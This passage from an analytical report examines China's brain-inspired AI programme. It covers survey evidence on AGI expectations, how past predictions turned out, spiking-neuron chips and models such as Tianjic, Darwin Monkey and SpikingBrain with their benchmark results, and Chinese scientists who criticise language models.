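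China was also short of computational neuroscientists, who would have to turn brain data into algorithms. A 2020 review, *Computational neuroscience*, describes active communities in the United States, France, Germany and Spain but calls China a "lacuna", or gap, though one with tremendous potential.

Hannas and colleagues concluded that the programme was a credible effort. They thought China was unlikely to achieve AGI soon, because the work was at an early stage and the published literature contained no breakthrough in a key area. They were less confident about what might happen after ten years or more. The evidence for the programme's credibility is stronger than the evidence that AGI was unlikely soon. Plans, budgets and new institutes show that officials and scientists were serious. To judge how close the work was to succeeding, Hannas and colleagues had to rely mostly on the absence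 of published breakthroughs and on the scientists' own expectations.

### What 49 answers can show

They asked about those expectations in an anonymous online survey of 42 questions in Chinese. They invited 390 specialists in brain-inspired AI and 452 generalists, who worked on AI or neuroscience more broadly. The survey ran from January 5 to March 4, 2020, a period that included the Spring Festival holiday and the outbreak of COVID-19. Only 24 specialists and 25 generalists completed it, or 5.8% of those invited.

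One survey question was whether brain-inspired AI research would lead to AGI, defined as "human-equivalent intelligence or better". Of all respondents, 74% said it would (83% of the specialists and 64% of the generalists). Among those who predicted AGI, 63% thought it was more than ten years away. The generalists were evenly split between five to ten years and more than ten, while the specialists leaned towards more than ten. In their summary, Hannas and colleagues call the specialists "more pessimistic about its prospects". This is true of the date, but a larger share of specialists than generalists expected the research to lead to AGI.

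With so few answers, chance alone makes the percentages uncertain. If the 49 respondents were a random sample of those invited, the margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people would be about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27/49) ≈ 0.12

The true share would then probably lie between about 61% and 86%. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points for the specialists alone and about 19 for the generalists. The gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance, since four more "yes" answers from the generalists would almost have closed it.

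The larger problem is that the respondents were not a random sample. People who believe in brain-inspired AI had more reason to answer 42 questions about it. Those who have built a career on it also have more reason to believe in it. The 793 people who did not complete the survey may have had different views. The share expecting AGI would be 4% if all of them would have said no and 98% if all of them would have said yes. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but it cannot be determined from the survey.

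The survey shows that a few dozen working scientists took the idea seriously, but not how common their view was. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues called the data "indeterminate". They also cited stronger evidence from the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, which polled researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The median Chinese respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 28 years and the median American in 76. Chinese researchers do seem to have been more optimistic, though their median forecast was still decades away, in 2044.

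The answers about obstacles are easier to trust because the respondents probably favoured the programme and had little reason to exaggerate its problems. Inadequate basic research was holding back China's next generation of AI, according to 92% of them, while only 16% blamed a lack of money. Prominent Chinese scientists have made the same complaint about research in public. Tan, one of the programme's founders, said that China was still following others in AI theory and that most of its innovations were in applications.

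Hannas and Chang call such complaints "valid but vacuous". They argue that theory crosses borders freely and that China is very good at putting foreign discoveries to use. If so, other countries could adopt a Chinese discovery about the brain just as easily, which weakens Hannas and Chang's warning that China might gain a lead nobody could close.

### How the predictions turned out

In November 2016 ten scientists, most of them from Shanghai, forecast "major breakthroughs in brain-like computers and brain-inspired artificial intelligence" by 2025. They did not say what would count as a breakthrough. Chinese laboratories had built brain-like computers by then, so that part of the forecast could generously be called correct. The part about brain-inspired AI failed in any ordinary sense, because the most capable AI systems at the end of 2025 were language models, which had improved through larger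 scale and better training rather than newly discovered principles of the brain. The late start of the China Brain Project partly excuses this, since it left only four of the nine years.

Hannas and colleagues report that about 84% of survey respondents expected brain-inspired AI to have more impact over the next five years than competing approaches. OpenAI published GPT-3 less than three months after the survey closed. By 2022 the same research group wrote that approaches based on big data and computing power received most of the resources and attention, in China and elsewhere. The gap in resources and attention was far wider by 2025.

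The wording leaves some doubt about whether all the respondents ranked brain-inspired AI first or some meant only that it would have an impact. They could apparently select several answers, since many, including 79% of the specialists, also chose neuromorphic computing. The prediction was wrong as a comparison between approaches. It holds if every neural network counts as brain-inspired, but that definition is too broad to distinguish which kind of AI would succeed. About 60% of respondents also saw universities as the driving force behind advances in AI, whereas companies have built nearly all the leading models since.

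| Prediction | Made | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major breakthroughs in brain-like computers | 2016 | 2025 | Debatable, since the forecast had no criterion |
| Major breakthroughs in brain-inspired AI | 2016 | 2025 | Wrong in the ordinary sense |
| Brain-inspired AI has more impact than its rivals (84% of respondents) | 2020 | 2025 | Wrong |
| China is unlikely to achieve AGI "soon" (the 2020 study) | 2020 | No date | Right so far by demanding definitions |
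| Maps of the brain's circuits and their activity at the mesoscopic scale (Poo and colleagues) | 2016 | 2036 | Open |
| Machines built like the brain that perform far better than it does (Huang Tiejun and colleagues) | 2019 | 2039 | Open |
| Brain-inspired AI leads to AGI (74% of respondents) | 2020 | No date | No failure could count against it |

The two predictions that have clearly failed were about how soon research on the brain would lead to advances in AI. The scientists who made them knew their own field well, but to be right they also had to judge how fast a rival approach would improve. Few people in 2016 foresaw how capable language models would become as they grew larger. The failures are a good reason to discount the dates specialists predict for their own approach, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the approach can eventually work.

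### Brain-computer interfaces

Progress is easier to measure in the part of the programme that connects brains to machines. A brain-computer interface records electrical signals from the brain and translates them into commands for a device. Researchers can measure how much information it transmits per second, and doctors can test whether a paralysed patient can use it to move a cursor or robotic arm. Electrodes on the scalp are safe but pick up a weak, blurred signal. Implanting them in the brain gives a much better signal but risks infection, bleeding and scarring.

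In 2017 a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the fastest scalp interface yet, at 6.3 bits per second. Choosing correctly among 40 symbols conveys about 5.3 bits, so this is a little more than one symbol per second. In 2019 another Chinese team described a portable 16-channel system for implanted electrodes. In 2020, however, Hannas and colleagues knew of few Chinese studies that had placed electrodes in people's brains. Developers in the United States had produced most of the implants that treat paralysis, Parkinson's disease, pain and depression. China's main advantage was having the world's largest supply of laboratory monkeys, since researchers usually test the most advanced interfaces on macaques first.

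Success with patients would be valuable, but it would be little evidence of progress towards human-level AI. An interface can learn which brain signals go with an intended movement without anyone knowing how the brain plans or reasons. In its 2023 study of Chinese AI research, CSET found 4,078 papers on brain-computer interfaces, only a few of which dealt specifically with AGI.

### The studies of 2022 and 2023

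After 2020 the CSET researchers expanded their research from brain-inspired AI to every route by which China might reach "general AI", meaning AI that can act on its own in unfamiliar situations, whether or not it resembles a human mind. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues described a prototype system for monitoring this work. It combined a database of Chinese scientists and institutes with automatic searches of journals, news and websites for Chinese and English keywords, such as "continual learning" and "common sense". The searches were meant to alert analysts to new developments.

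The researchers reported one success and one failure. The success concerned Xiamen University, which had run an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011 and then disappeared from an international list of AGI programmes. Searches in 2021 found a revived AI institute there, whose members said that their research would lead to AGI. People at the university had also written 93 papers with the technology company Tencent and 46 with Huawei. The researchers conceded that they had not found an active AGI programme but called this "a distinction without a difference". That is too generous to their system, because many universities study machine vision and publish with large technology companies, and such a loose standard would flag many of them.

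The researchers overlooked AI development in Wuhan. They had not noticed that, as early as 2015, a school at Wuhan University had published more AI papers in Chinese journals than any other institution in their ranking. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre in the city in May 2021. Two months later the academy's Institute of Automation announced a model that used the centre's computers to combine images, text and sound. One of the institute's scientists said that the model was inspired by GPT-3. The researchers had therefore overlooked a product of big data and computing power, the approach that the 2020 study had treated mainly as a contrast to brain-inspired AI.

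For the 2023 study, CSET examined papers that Chinese scientists published between 2018 and 2022. Its researchers chose 12 subjects that they considered steps towards AGI, including memory, reasoning, robotics and learning from few examples. They searched for papers on these subjects in Chinese and English, asked an expert to pick out the relevant ones, and followed up on the scientists who wrote the most interesting ones. They found 850 papers by more than 2,000 people, covering all 12 subjects, and another 61 that discussed AGI in general. CSET concluded that China's claim to be working towards AGI was genuine.

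The study supports this in that many Chinese scientists work on relevant problems. It does not show what share of Chinese AI research they represent, because the researchers excluded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and face recognition. It also does not show that China is unusual, because scientists in any country with a large AI community study memory, reasoning and robotics, and the researchers did not run the same search for another country. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders could not reproduce their selection, since it depended on expert opinion.

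CSET also reports that five institutions in Beijing accounted for 587 of the papers, or 70%. This figure is probably too high because it is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals, so a paper with authors from two of them counts twice. Across the whole collection, 370 Chinese institutions averaged 3.9 papers each, which adds up to more than 1,400, although there were only 850 papers. Beijing is very likely still the main centre, but its share may be well below 70%.

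By 2023 the researchers had also become less sure that brain-inspired AI was the best approach. They wrote that modelling human cognition might not be the quickest or most likely way to reach AGI, and that the debate between supporters of that approach and supporters of language models was "far from resolved".

Their policy advice changed less. In 2020 they saw no evidence to justify an AI "race" and recommended international agreements on safety, which 96% of their Chinese respondents had supported. They also wanted the United States to set up an organisation to track foreign science through published sources. In 2022 they proposed starting it with about eleven staff, most of them able to read Chinese. In 2023 they added that both countries should keep their scientific journals open to each other, because secrecy could cause a false alarm like the American one over a "missile gap" with the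 Soviet Union.

The researchers had a reason to present Chinese research as important and overlooked, because the proposed organisation would do the same kind of work they did, and Hannas had previously been the CIA's senior expert on open sources about China. The advice could still be right, and their failure to notice Wuhan is a fair argument for more staff. But having more people read Chinese papers would not have solved the main weakness of the three studies, which measured plans, money and publications and never tested what the machines could do.

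## Chinese brain-inspired machines and what they have shown

Chinese laboratories have built several machines of the kind scientists proposed in 2016, and have published results that can be compared with those of ordinary AI. Most of the machines use spiking neurons. Some builders have described their machines as steps towards general intelligence.

### How a spiking neuron works

Spiking networks for AI often use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which also serves in brain simulations. Calculated one time step at a time, with a resting voltage of zero, its voltage *V* is:

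*V*ₜ = λ × *V*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ

Here *x*ₜ is the new input and λ is the share of the old voltage that remains after some has leaked away. Suppose that half of the voltage leaks away at each step, each incoming spike adds 0.6, and the neuron fires and resets to zero when it reaches a threshold of 1. Three incoming spikes in a row make the neuron fire, but the same three with gaps between them do not:

| Time step | Input, spikes in a row | Voltage | Input, spikes with gaps | Voltage |
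|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.05 (fires, resets to 0) | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.79 |

An ordinary artificial neuron that added up the three inputs would give the same output in both cases.

Spikes can save energy because they replace multiplication with addition. A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron only needs to add the weight when a spike arrives and can otherwise stay idle. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result at 0.23 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and the energy for an addition alone at 0.03. By these figures, spikes save energy on arithmetic if a neuron needs no more than seven of them to convey what an ordinary unit conveys with one number. A suitable chip can also avoid fetching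 the weights of silent neurons from memory. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, gain much less because they work to a fixed clock whether or not any spikes arrive.

The all-or-nothing spike also makes these networks hard to train. Backpropagation depends on how much the output changes when a weight changes slightly, and a spiking neuron's output usually doesn't change at all. In the example, raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.61 changes neither result, but at about 0.76 the neuron on the right fires. Engineers get around this by treating the jump as a smooth slope during training, or by training an ordinary network and converting it to a spiking one. Each step also depends on the one before, which slows training on chips designed to do many things at once, and a badly chosen threshold leaves some neurons silent and others firing constantly.

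### Tianjic and the riderless bicycle

Tsinghua University's Tianjic chip became widely known in 2019, when Pei, Deng and colleagues described it in the *Nature* paper *Towards artificial general intelligence with hybrid Tianjic chip architecture*. Other chips ran either spiking or ordinary neural networks efficiently, whereas Tianjic could run both and pass signals between them. Its 156 cores held about 40,000 neurons and 10 million synapses.

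A single chip steered a riderless bicycle that followed a person, avoided obstacles and obeyed spoken commands. An ordinary image network detected the person, a spiking network recognised the commands, and further networks tracked the person, kept the bicycle upright and chose between actions. Pei and colleagues reported that, across a range of networks, the chip had 1.6 to 100 times the throughput of an Nvidia GPU and 12 to 10,000 times its energy efficiency. The advantage therefore depended heavily on the network.

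The team expected the chip to stimulate the development of AGI by providing a more general hardware platform. The demonstration supports the claim that the chip can run a wider range of networks. The bicycle itself was not general, because engineers had designed a separate network for each job, and the experiment did not test whether the system could learn a job that nobody had prepared it for.

### Darwin, from a chip to two billion neurons

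Zhejiang University's Darwin project has concentrated on building larger computers. In 2020 it announced the Darwin Mouse, which has 792 chips and 120 million spiking neurons, somewhat more than a mouse has. In August 2025 it announced the Darwin Monkey, which has 960 newer chips and more than 2 billion neurons. The largest earlier neuromorphic computer, Intel's Hala Point, had 1.15 billion.

The Darwin Monkey is named after the macaque, whose brain has about 6 billion neurons, roughly three times as many as the machine. It falls much further short in synapses, with just over 100 billion, or about 50 per neuron, whereas neurons in a primate's brain typically have thousands. It uses about 2,000 watts, a hundred times as much as a human brain.

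The university presented the Darwin Monkey as a tool for both AI and brain research. It reported that the machine had run a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to solve mathematical problems and write text, and had carried out preliminary simulations of animal brains. Running the model showed that the hardware could handle a practical workload, but the model's abilities came from DeepSeek's training. The simulations are limited by the same shortage of measurements as the Human Brain Project was.

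### Fewer but more complicated neurons

Another Chinese team, He, Xu and colleagues (2024), proposed pursuing more general AI by making each neuron more complex, instead of the usual approach of making networks bigger. In *Network model with internal complexity bridges artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, they built a network from the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model of a neuron and showed mathematically that one such neuron could behave like a group of four simpler spiking neurons. In their experiments, this network performed about as well as a larger network of simple neurons.

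The results show that a network can use fewer neurons if each one is more complex, but they don't show that this is worth doing. According to figures in Carlsmith's report, simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about a hundred times as much computation as simulating a simple one, so replacing four simple neurons with one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would reduce the number of neurons but increase the computation. Xu Bo and Li Guoqi, who helped lead this work, also lead the SpikingBrain project. In the project's first paper, Pan and colleagues write that Hodgkin-Huxley models are too slow and inefficient for language models, and they chose a neuron even simpler than the usual one.

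### SpikingBrain, a converted language model

SpikingBrain is the most ambitious Chinese attempt to combine spikes with a modern language model. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences released two versions in 2025, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

Pan and colleagues built both models from Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They changed its design and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens, which they describe as about 2% of the data that training from scratch typically requires. That figure is a fair measure of the data used for the conversion, but the finished models also depend on what Qwen had already learned.

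The most important change was to attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. In an ordinary transformer, each token has a "query", a "key" and a "value". The model compares the new token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and combines their values according to how well they match. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons, and one of a million tokens requires about 500 billion. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a table of numbers *S*, which stays the same size:

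*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜᵀ*v*ₜ

*o*ₜ = *q*ₜ*S*ₜ

The first line adds the new token's key *k* and value *v* to the table, and the second uses the query *q* to read an output *o* from it. The computation per token no longer grows with the length of the text. But a fixed-size table cannot keep every detail of a long text, so the 7-billion-parameter version alternates linear attention with layers that compare each token exactly, but only with about the 4,000 tokens before it.

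The second change turned the signals between layers into spikes. Each layer's threshold is a third of the average size of its signals. If the average is 0.9, the threshold is 0.3, and a signal of 1.5 becomes five spikes. To save time, a chip can send the five in binary, with one spike worth 1, then a silent step, then one spike worth 4.

These neurons do not leak, and the timing of their inputs carries no separate information. On a GPU, the software leaves out the time steps and uses the number 5, so on the GPUs that Pan and colleagues used, SpikingBrain is an ordinary network whose signals take whole-number values. It would send actual spikes only on a neuromorphic chip.

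The team trained both versions on hundreds of C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX, and one run lasted more than two weeks without interruption. The 7-billion-parameter version used 23.4% of the chips' theoretical computing power during training, close to the 25.8% it achieved on Nvidia's A800, a chip made for the Chinese market. When running the finished model, a MetaX chip processed text at 77% to 93% of the speed of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. These results are useful evidence that developers can train moderately sized language models on Chinese hardware, whether or not the models resemble a brain.

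### Where the hundredfold speed-up comes from

Pan and colleagues report that for an input of 4 million tokens, or roughly three million English words, SpikingBrain produces its first token of output more than 100 times as fast as Qwen. They did not measure Qwen at this length because it would have required too many resources, so they extrapolated from its times on shorter inputs. This is reasonable, since the computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the input length. The longest input they tested on both models was a million tokens. Using 32 Nvidia H100 chips, SpikingBrain took 1.05 seconds to produce its first token and Qwen took 27.9, a 26.5-fold difference.

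The advantage is much smaller for texts of more common length. On a single MetaX chip with one standard software package, SpikingBrain took 16.0 seconds to process 128,000 tokens and write 128 more, compared with 38.5 seconds for Qwen. At 32,000 tokens, SpikingBrain was slightly slower, taking 8.5 seconds compared with Qwen's 8.0.

None of this speed comes from spikes. Pan and colleagues tested their changes separately and in combination on a smaller model. With an input of 128,000 tokens, the original model took 12.6 seconds to produce its first token. The new attention cut this to 4.7 seconds, while spikes alone made no difference, because a GPU handles them as whole numbers. Mistral-7B, an ordinary language model from 2023 that also limits how far back its attention reaches, was about as fast as SpikingBrain at this length with another software package.

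The new attention also made the smaller model worse at retrieving details from long texts. When Pan and colleagues tested whether it could find an item in a text of 8,000 tokens, it succeeded 98% of the time with ordinary attention but only 44% of the time with SpikingBrain's mixture. At 4,000 tokens, which the exact layers could still cover, the mixture succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers expect more training on long texts to narrow the gap, as it has in other companies' models. The weaker retrieval makes the headline speed figure less useful to someone who needs a particular detail from a very long text.

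### The energy savings are estimates

The same paper estimates that spikes could cut the energy used for arithmetic by 97.7%. Each signal in the 7-billion-parameter version becomes 1.13 spikes on average, and each spike triggers one addition:

1.13 × 0.03 ≈ 0.034 picojoules

Pan and colleagues compare this with 1.5 picojoules for the same step in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes spikes about 43 times as efficient. But ordinary chips can also work with 8-bit whole numbers, which use 0.23 picojoules per step. That change accounts for a factor of 6.5, leaving a factor of just under 7 for spikes.

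For the version of SpikingBrain that people can run today, this large energy saving is theoretical, and nobody measured it on a chip. The calculation assumes idealised hardware that does nothing unless a spike arrives, and it leaves out the circuits needed to detect and route spikes. Pan and colleagues point out that memory delivers weights in blocks, so a chip may have to fetch the weights of silent neurons too. The number of spikes also varies between texts and layers.

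### SpikingBrain 2.0

The second generation trades some speed for better memory. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model from Alibaba. The converted model has 5 billion parameters and 36 layers. Of these layers, 26 use a form of linear attention that has several tables and updates only some of them for each token. Nine select promising blocks of earlier text and search them exactly, and the last keeps ordinary attention. The main conversion took 14 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what the first generation needed, and the team used Nvidia A100 chips instead of MetaX ones.

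The reported speed-up at 4 million tokens is about tenfold, not a hundredfold. At 512,000 tokens, the first token arrives 4.5 times as fast as with the original model, but each later token arrives only 1.12 times as fast. The smaller speed-up matters more to someone who wants a long answer.

Neither generation is more capable overall than the models it came from:

| Converted model | Test | Score | Ordinary Qwen model | Score |
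|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8% | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2% |
| SpikingBrain-7B | Knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 71.6% | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.7% |
| SpikingBrain-7B, further trained | Following instructions (IFEval) | 42.7% | Qwen2.5-7B, further trained | 73.2% |
| SpikingBrain-76B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.6% | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% |
| SpikingBrain 2.0 | General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.0% | Qwen3-4B | 73.1% |
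| SpikingBrain 2.0, best reasoning version | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 43.3% | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 73.3% |

Qwen2.5-7B has two MMLU scores because the team used different testing software for the two versions of SpikingBrain. The first-generation scores in the table come from models without spikes, and adding spikes lowered average scores by about another 2%.

Pan and colleagues describe the first generation of SpikingBrain as comparable to open models of similar size, which is true for some of those models. SpikingBrain-7B matched Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge and beat it on Chinese. But SpikingBrain was converted from Qwen, and a converted model's quality depends heavily on the original, so Qwen is the fairer baseline. Before further training, the 76-billion-parameter version scored below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all five of the team's tests. SpikingBrain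 2.0 did beat Qwen3-4B on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 65.9% to 62.1%, but that comparison used the basic version of Qwen3-4B, while the team had converted a version already trained to follow instructions.

Some of these gaps probably come from training data. Alibaba has better private data than the public collections the team used, and it gave its reasoning model more training. The results give no sign that the new design is more capable, though they do not prove it is less so.

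Pan and colleagues also designed a chip circuit for spikes. In simulation, it drew 46.5% to 48.1% less power than a circuit for ordinary 8-bit arithmetic and took up 70.6% less space. This is better evidence than the earlier calculation because it covers an actual circuit design. However, the energy needed for a whole answer also depends on how long the chip takes, and this circuit receives each number over several time steps. Because neuromorphic hardware is, in their words, "not yet widely available", the researchers also made a version without spikes for ordinary chips. They do not claim that SpikingBrain is close to general intelligence, and they recommend it for long texts and for devices with little power or memory.

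### CATS Net and the learning of concepts

Guo, Chen and colleagues at the Institute of Automation and Peking University published CATS Net, which has no spiking neurons, in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (2026). They wanted to model how people form a concept such as "apple" from experience and then use it when no apple is present.

The system has two parts. One receives a picture and outputs "yes" or "no". The other receives a concept, represented as a list of 20 numbers, and turns it into settings between 0 and 1 that strengthen or weaken signals in the first part. With the list for "apple", the network detects whether a picture shows an apple, and with another list it detects something else. Training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting the lists. An existing image network, ResNet50, does the initial visual processing.

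On 1,000 kinds of object, accuracy for each kind ranged from 86% to 100% on new pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then tested whether one network could pass a concept to another. A "teacher" network learned 100 kinds of object, and a "student" learned all but one of them. A third network learned to translate the teacher's lists into the student's. When the student received the translated list for the missing kind, it answered correctly 73% of the time on average, well above chance, without further training. The team repeated the test with each of the 100 kinds left out in turn.

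In another experiment from the same paper, the researchers replaced the learned concepts with lists that an older program had derived from how words occur together in text. Given the list for the name of an unfamiliar object, the network was right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for lists based on people's judgments of how similar objects are. Concepts from text therefore worked at least as well as concepts from another network's visual experience, although the two training procedures differed.

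The experiments with CATS Net do not support the Chinese Academy of Sciences' broad claim that it offers a way to overcome a basic limit of language models. The Academy's website says these models cannot form new concepts from experience because they depend on existing text. The experiments included no language model, and people had already sorted the training pictures into categories. CATS Net learned its own way of representing categories such as apples, but it did not form the categories itself. ResNet50 had also been trained on a large collection of labelled photographs before the experiment began.

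Guo and colleagues are more careful, saying that the system deals mainly with visible things and that ideas such as "justice" would be harder. They call such systems a possible "practical step" towards AI that represents the world in a more human-like way. To test the likeness, they compared the network's concepts with brain scans of 26 people naming pictures. The correlation with activity in the visual region they studied was 0.04, while noise in the scans capped the possible value at about 0.25. The original image network scored 0.007, so the concepts captured something extra about the brain but left most of the pattern unexplained.

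### What "brain-scale" counts

*BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) describes software for training language models on a new Sunway supercomputer with more than 37 million processor cores. The software trained a model with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and could handle one with 174 trillion, a figure the paper compares to the number of synapses in the human brain. The paper's title describes the software as "targeting brain scale pretrained models", although the system does not copy the brain.

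The comparison is fair only in terms of numbers. The paper was about how large a model the computer could train and how fast, and it did not present a finished 174-trillion-parameter model with human abilities. GPT-3, with about a thousandth as many parameters, had already shown a wide range of language skills.

A parameter is also much simpler than a synapse. It is a single number, whereas a synapse has its own timing and changes with use. Engineers can even add parameters without adding any ability. To build SpikingBrain-76B, Pan and colleagues copied many of the 7-billion-parameter model's layers 16 times, in a design called a mixture of experts that uses only some of the copies for each token. The copies were identical at first, so the extra parameters became useful only as training made the copies differ. The finished model uses about 12 billion of its parameters for each token.

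| System | Size | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 neurons | Follows smells, seeks its preferred temperature and learns |
| Tianjic | About 40,000 neurons | Ran the networks that steered a bicycle |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion neurons | Ran an existing language model |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 76 billion parameters | Scored slightly below a model with 7 billion |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters | Performed many kinds of language task |
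| BaGuaLu | Up to 174 trillion parameters | Showed that a supercomputer could train models of this size |

Size still matters when other things are equal, as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed. But a "brain-scale" machine may have neither enough data and training to make use of its parameters nor the right connections to simulate a brain.

### Do features of the brain add ability?

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) argue in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that AI still has much to learn from neuroscience. They note that convolutional networks, which brought the breakthrough in image recognition, drew on research into the visual cortex. They also argue that human intelligence rests on skills humans share with other animals, such as moving about and adapting to new surroundings, and that AI is weakest at these. They propose an "embodied Turing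 test", in which an artificial animal would have to interact with its environment as skilfully as its living counterpart.

By contrast, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their ideas about how minds work into programs, which helps for a while, but general methods that use more computing power then overtake them. Language models fit this pattern well, but robots, which still lag behind, better fit the argument of Zador and colleagues. Of the Chinese machines, only Tianjic's bicycle had to deal with the physical world, and its task was far easier than an animal's.

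Researchers can test whether a feature of the brain adds ability by training the same network on the same data with and without it. Pan and colleagues did this for spikes and found that they slightly lowered the score on general knowledge, from 61.8% to 61.2%. Guo and colleagues compared concepts that the network could adjust with fixed random ones. Adjustable concepts raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the full network, and from 79% to 95% in a much smaller one. That is a real gain, but on a single task, and the feature responsible is not unique to brains, since language models also learn a list of numbers for each token.

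The label "brain-inspired" makes the evidence harder to interpret. Pan and colleagues compare linear attention to human memory and to the branches of neurons, but engineers developed it in 2020 to reduce the computation that transformers need. The Qwen team and Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, have adopted similar mixtures of attention for the same reason. SpikingBrain's speed therefore comes from efficient engineering rather than from discoveries about the brain.

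Efficiency could still make AI more capable. If spiking chips saved as much energy as Pan and colleagues estimate, a developer with a fixed supply of electricity could run larger models or run them for longer on each problem. This would matter especially in China, which has limited access to the best foreign chips. But the savings would have to be achieved on real hardware, and ordinary chips are also improving.

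Some Chinese researchers are trying to copy the way the brain learns, which would be a more fundamental change. A team led by Wang Zuoren of the Institute of Neuroscience, with Liu Chenglin, one of the scientists who promoted brain-inspired machines in 2016, replaced backpropagation with a second network that determines how the first one changes. According to the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology's *New Brain-Inspired Learning Framework* (2025), the method worked on tasks in vision, robot control and learning by trial and reward. This shows that backpropagation is not the only way to train such networks. The method would show an advantage in ability only if it learned something that backpropagation cannot, or learned the same things from less data.

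None of these machines has shown the brain's ability to learn from little data. SpikingBrain relied on earlier training on trillions of tokens, and CATS Net's vision relied on earlier training on a large collection of labelled photographs, so neither tested whether a brain-like design could learn without that much data. A machine would provide much stronger evidence of this ability if it matched a good language model after training on no more text than a person could read.

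## Chinese critics of language models and the Chinese laboratories that build them

China's most capable AI systems are ordinary language models, whose design draws little on the brain. Several of the country's leading AI scientists argue that such models will never reach human level on their own. Some of these critics also build language models, so the disagreement is mostly about what the models lack and whether scaling them up will provide it.

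### What the critics object to

Zhu Songchun, the director of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), is the harshest critic. Hannas and colleagues, who collected the critics' statements in January 2025, quote him as saying that enlarging existing models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence". He compares China's work on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. He argues that these models lack a cognitive architecture, an overall design that divides work such as memory and planning among different parts. He also says that nobody can interpret how they work, that they may leak their training data, and that they cannot reason about causes or mathematics.

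The complaint about mathematics is less convincing now, given GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath. Some of Zhu's other complaints do not depend on test scores, so they are harder to refute or to use in a forecast.

Zeng Yi, who leads a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is building a platform for general AI out of spiking neural networks. He says that only a machine that mirrors the brain's structure and mechanisms, and the way evolution works, can be "truly meaningful and beneficial to humans". His claim is partly about what kind of AI is worth having, but insofar as it is about ability, it has little support so far, because China's spiking machines have not yet shown an ability that ordinary networks lack.

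Huang Tiejun and Tang Jie expect language models to keep improving as they get larger. Huang describes the models' abilities as a "static" product of big data, and thinks general AI will also need real-time information from several senses and ideas from the brain. Tang, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, founded Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), one of China's leading language-model companies. He has said that scaling still has a long way to go but does not guarantee human-level AI, for which models must also be "embodied in the world". He thinks the brain can inspire engineers even if their machines work differently from it.

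Tang was more specific in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference that Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that people are still far ahead of models in combining their senses, in memory and continual learning, and in awareness of their own thinking. The AAAI panel in the United States had also named memory and continual learning. Scientists in both countries read the same papers and study similar models, so Chinese doubts about language models are not independent evidence against them.

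### A virtual child and a test to match

Zhu wants to start from motivation instead of data. Hannas and colleagues report that he sets three conditions for general AI: it must handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance; it must generate its own tasks; and it must be driven by values, whereas today's models are driven by data.

BIGAI's best-known attempt is Tong Tong, a virtual girl in a simulated home. The institute presented it in January 2024 and compared it to a child of three or four. In demonstrations, Tong Tong straightened a crooked picture and wiped up spilled milk without instructions. These demonstrations illustrate what Zhu means by a machine that finds its own tasks. They are weak evidence of generality, though, because a simulated home contains only what programmers put there, and a three-year-old can cope with homes that nobody designed for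 a test.

Zhu and his colleagues proposed the Tong Test to evaluate such agents. It requires an agent to deal with objects and other agents in a changing environment. The test covers five abilities (vision, language, cognition, movement and learning) and five kinds of value, from basic concern for oneself to the values of a group. A chatbot that only responds to questions would presumably do badly, however good its answers were.

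Zhu's test is based on his own theory, so a high score would mean that a machine is general in his sense. But a machine could score low and still match people at cognitive tasks, which is the standard most definitions of human-level AI use.

Hannas and colleagues suggest that built-in values would also appeal to Chinese officials, because large statistical models are hard to censor. This is a plausible motive for funding Zhu, but it has no bearing on whether his approach will work.

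### Learning through a body

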